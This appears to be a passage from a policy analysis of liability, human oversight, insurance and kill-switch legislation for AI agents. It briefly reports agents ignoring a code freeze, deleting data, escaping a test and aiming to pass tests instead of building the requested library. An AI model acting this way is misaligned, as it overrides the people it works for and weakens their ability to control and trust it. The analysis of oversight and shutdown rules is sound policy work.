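The foreseeability defence can also discourage testing. A firm whose tests show that its agent leaks customers' data in 2% of cases can hardly call a leak unforeseeable, while a firm that never tested might try to. But not testing is also legally risky. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline. A court could assume the same about missing test results.

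### Ferguson on agents as tools

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson saw human-like descriptions of AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson wanted to use the FTC's existing powers and did not think this was the time for new laws.

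*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) also cites Ferguson, who says AI companies had claimed that systems escaped human control, but audit trails later showed that the systems had followed instructions. Not every failure fits this pattern, since Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's code freeze. But a firm can also be responsible for an agent that disobeys, because someone decided what the agent could access. Brinsa makes this point about PocketOS, whose agent never exceeded its access.

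Ferguson's remarks are not law, as Brinsa also stresses. The FTC proposed a policy statement on AI in July 2026, but it concerns companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. Ferguson has also opposed holding developers liable for everything their customers do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the maker of a product with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. Together, Ferguson's positions put more responsibility on a firm that directs an agent than on the developer of a general-purpose model.

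Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to become an unofficial national standard. Firms would need unalterable records of who authorized a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits applied. Many firms would not meet this standard, since about half of the UK chief information officers in Dataiku's poll could not produce an audit trail.

American hacking law has a gap that favours AI agents over employees. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. At a Senate hearing that Zweifel-Keegan describes, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that this intent requirement makes it hard to extend civil and criminal hacking laws to AI agents. An employee who breaks into a competitor's system to finish a task does so intentionally, but if an agent does the same and nobody at the firm wanted it to, a prosecutor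 may be unable to find a person who intended the break-in.

### Real checks and nominal approvers

Liability gives a firm a reason to pay for oversight, but the firm will choose whatever kind reduces its liability most cheaply. Suppose an agent writes price quotes, and its mistakes would cost customers $500 a month if nobody checked them. Having a manager approve the quotes almost unread costs the firm $50 a month and reduces the harm to $480. Careful checking costs $250 a month and reduces the harm to $100. The last three columns of the table show the cost of checking plus the compensation the firm can expect to pay under different rules.

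| Oversight | Harm to customers | Firm pays for all harm | Firm pays nothing if somebody approved the quote | Firm pays nothing if somebody checked it carefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Nominal approver | $480 | $530 | $50 | $530 |
| Careful checking | $100 | $350 | $250 | $250 |

The firm chooses careful checking if it has to pay for all harm, or if only careful checking excuses it from liability. If a signature is enough to excuse it, the firm chooses the nominal approver, and customers are hardly better off than with no oversight. To enforce a rule that requires careful checking, a court would have to examine more than the signature. It could ask how many documents the manager approved per hour, whether she had the time and knowledge to judge them, and how often she rejected one.

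The nominal approver may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little power to control. Because reviewers often miss errors even when they look for them, a firm can nearly always say after a failure that its approver should have caught the mistake.

Blaming the employee who approved an agent's action can hurt the firm in court. If she was careless, vicarious liability makes the firm pay for the harm. To avoid liability, the firm has to show that she behaved reasonably, which is difficult once it has blamed her. Blaming her therefore protects the executives who chose the agent, and perhaps the firm's reputation, better than it protects the firm's money. Blaming an outside contractor is more useful to the firm, because it is generally not liable for a contractor's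 carelessness in the way it is for an employee's.

### European duties and cybersecurity guidance

The European Union's AI Act (2024) partly rules out human approvers who oversee a system in name only. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the firm that deploys the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

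These duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. An agent that matches invoices to orders would not normally count as one, even if it could bankrupt the firm. The Act also concerns the overseer's qualifications and powers more than how well she checks the agent's work. A trained manager with full authority to reject an agent's decisions can still approve 300 a day without reading them.

Under the 2024 text, the duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. On either timetable, it is too early to tell whether the duties lead firms to check more carefully.

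Official guidance can affect a firm's liability even though ignoring it doesn't in itself break the law. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies issued guidance on agentic AI in May 2026, and a court deciding what reasonable care required may compare a firm's conduct with it. Ignoring the guidance therefore adds legal risk, and following it gives a firm some evidence that it took reasonable care.

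### Insurance and the price of checking

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, because a firm with full cover at a fixed premium gains nothing by preventing claims. It can also strengthen the effect if the premium depends on what the firm does. In the example of the price quotes, if the firm has to pay for all harm and its insurer charges the expected cost of claims, the premium would be $480 a month with a nominal approver and $100 with careful checking. Careful checking costs $200 more but saves $380 in premiums, so the firm buys it. This works only if the insurer can tell careful checking from nominal approval. If the insurer's application form asks only whether a person approves the agent's work, the firm will use a nominal approver.

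Since January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A firm therefore has to read its own policy to find out whether it is covered. An exclusion leaves the risk with the firm, which gives it a strong reason to check its agents or use fewer of them, provided it could afford to pay a claim. A start-up with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, even if its agent does $5 million of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the largest losses.

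Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI products that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses each product before insuring it, which gives the buyer an outside check. But cover for underperformance does not pay for mistakes within the expected error rate. If an agent gets 5% of its answers wrong, as the insurer expected, a customer may still sue over one of them.

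Such policies may not change how firms supervise agents. An insurer could check by comparing claims from similar firms before and after it started requiring separate backups, limits on access or random checks of the agents' work.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

American legislators have also proposed directly regulating the ability to stop an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026.

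The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would not cover a firm that only uses agents in its own business. The companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users and shut it down altogether. They would have 15 days to report serious incidents. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step. Disobeying the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

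The bill's definition of an incident sets a very high threshold for harm but covers loss of control very broadly. Unintended conduct counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, and the PocketOS deletion came nowhere near either threshold. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts, which includes any case outside testing in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this covers a coding agent that aims to pass a customer's tests instead of building the library, and developers might have to report such cases constantly. The bill may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors cite as a reason for it, because OpenAI was testing the agents involved and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. It is unclear whether that exclusion still applies after an agent escapes its test.

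An order would affect firms that deploy agents even though the bill does not regulate them. The developer would have to warn its users only "to the extent practicable", and an appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order. A firm that processes all its invoices through one model could be unable to pay suppliers the same day. The Secretary would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move customers' operations to a backup system or an earlier version, but a careful firm would arrange its own alternative.

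The bill's prospects are uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on September 15 that Kennedy was about to introduce a separate kill switch bill in the Senate, and that there was no timetable for a vote on it or two other AI bills.

Some supporters expect an off switch to increase the use of agents. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. That would happen if buyers were willing to pay for control, but the sponsors' announcement gives no evidence about buyers. It cites only a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down, and answering a poll doesn't require voters to pay for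 an agent or do without its work.
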